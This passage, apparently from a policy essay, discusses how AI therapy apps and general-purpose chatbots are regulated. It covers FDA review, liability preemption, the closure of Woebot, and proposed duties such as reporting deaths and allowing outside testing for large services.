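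Zuckerman replied that the distinction between wellness and treatment fails to protect vulnerable users, who can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed a warning telling them to seek it. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted rigorous trials of any AI therapy tool. Access to an app helps little if the app doesn't work, and it can do harm if the app persuades someone to stop looking for better help.

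Abrams also worried that once the FDA authorises a device, its maker may use that decision as a defence when someone sues. Some makers already do this. In 2008 the US Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims against makers of devices that had passed the FDA's most demanding review.

Those who want stricter rules and those who want looser ones both have a point, but the present rules serve neither group well. The therapy app Woebot closed largely because of the cost of meeting FDA requirements that general-purpose chatbots did not face. If regulators tightened the rules for therapy apps alone, more people would probably turn to chatbots that nobody has tested as therapy. Looser rules for everyone would keep the apps available but leave users with little evidence about which ones help.

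A company can meet some duties without limiting the service for people who use it at night. It can report deaths, let outsiders test its model and be truthful about what happens to a message about suicide. These duties cost money that a small developer may not have, so a regulator could apply them first to services with more than, say, a million users. That would include the general-purpose chatbots that people without a doctor are most likely to try.
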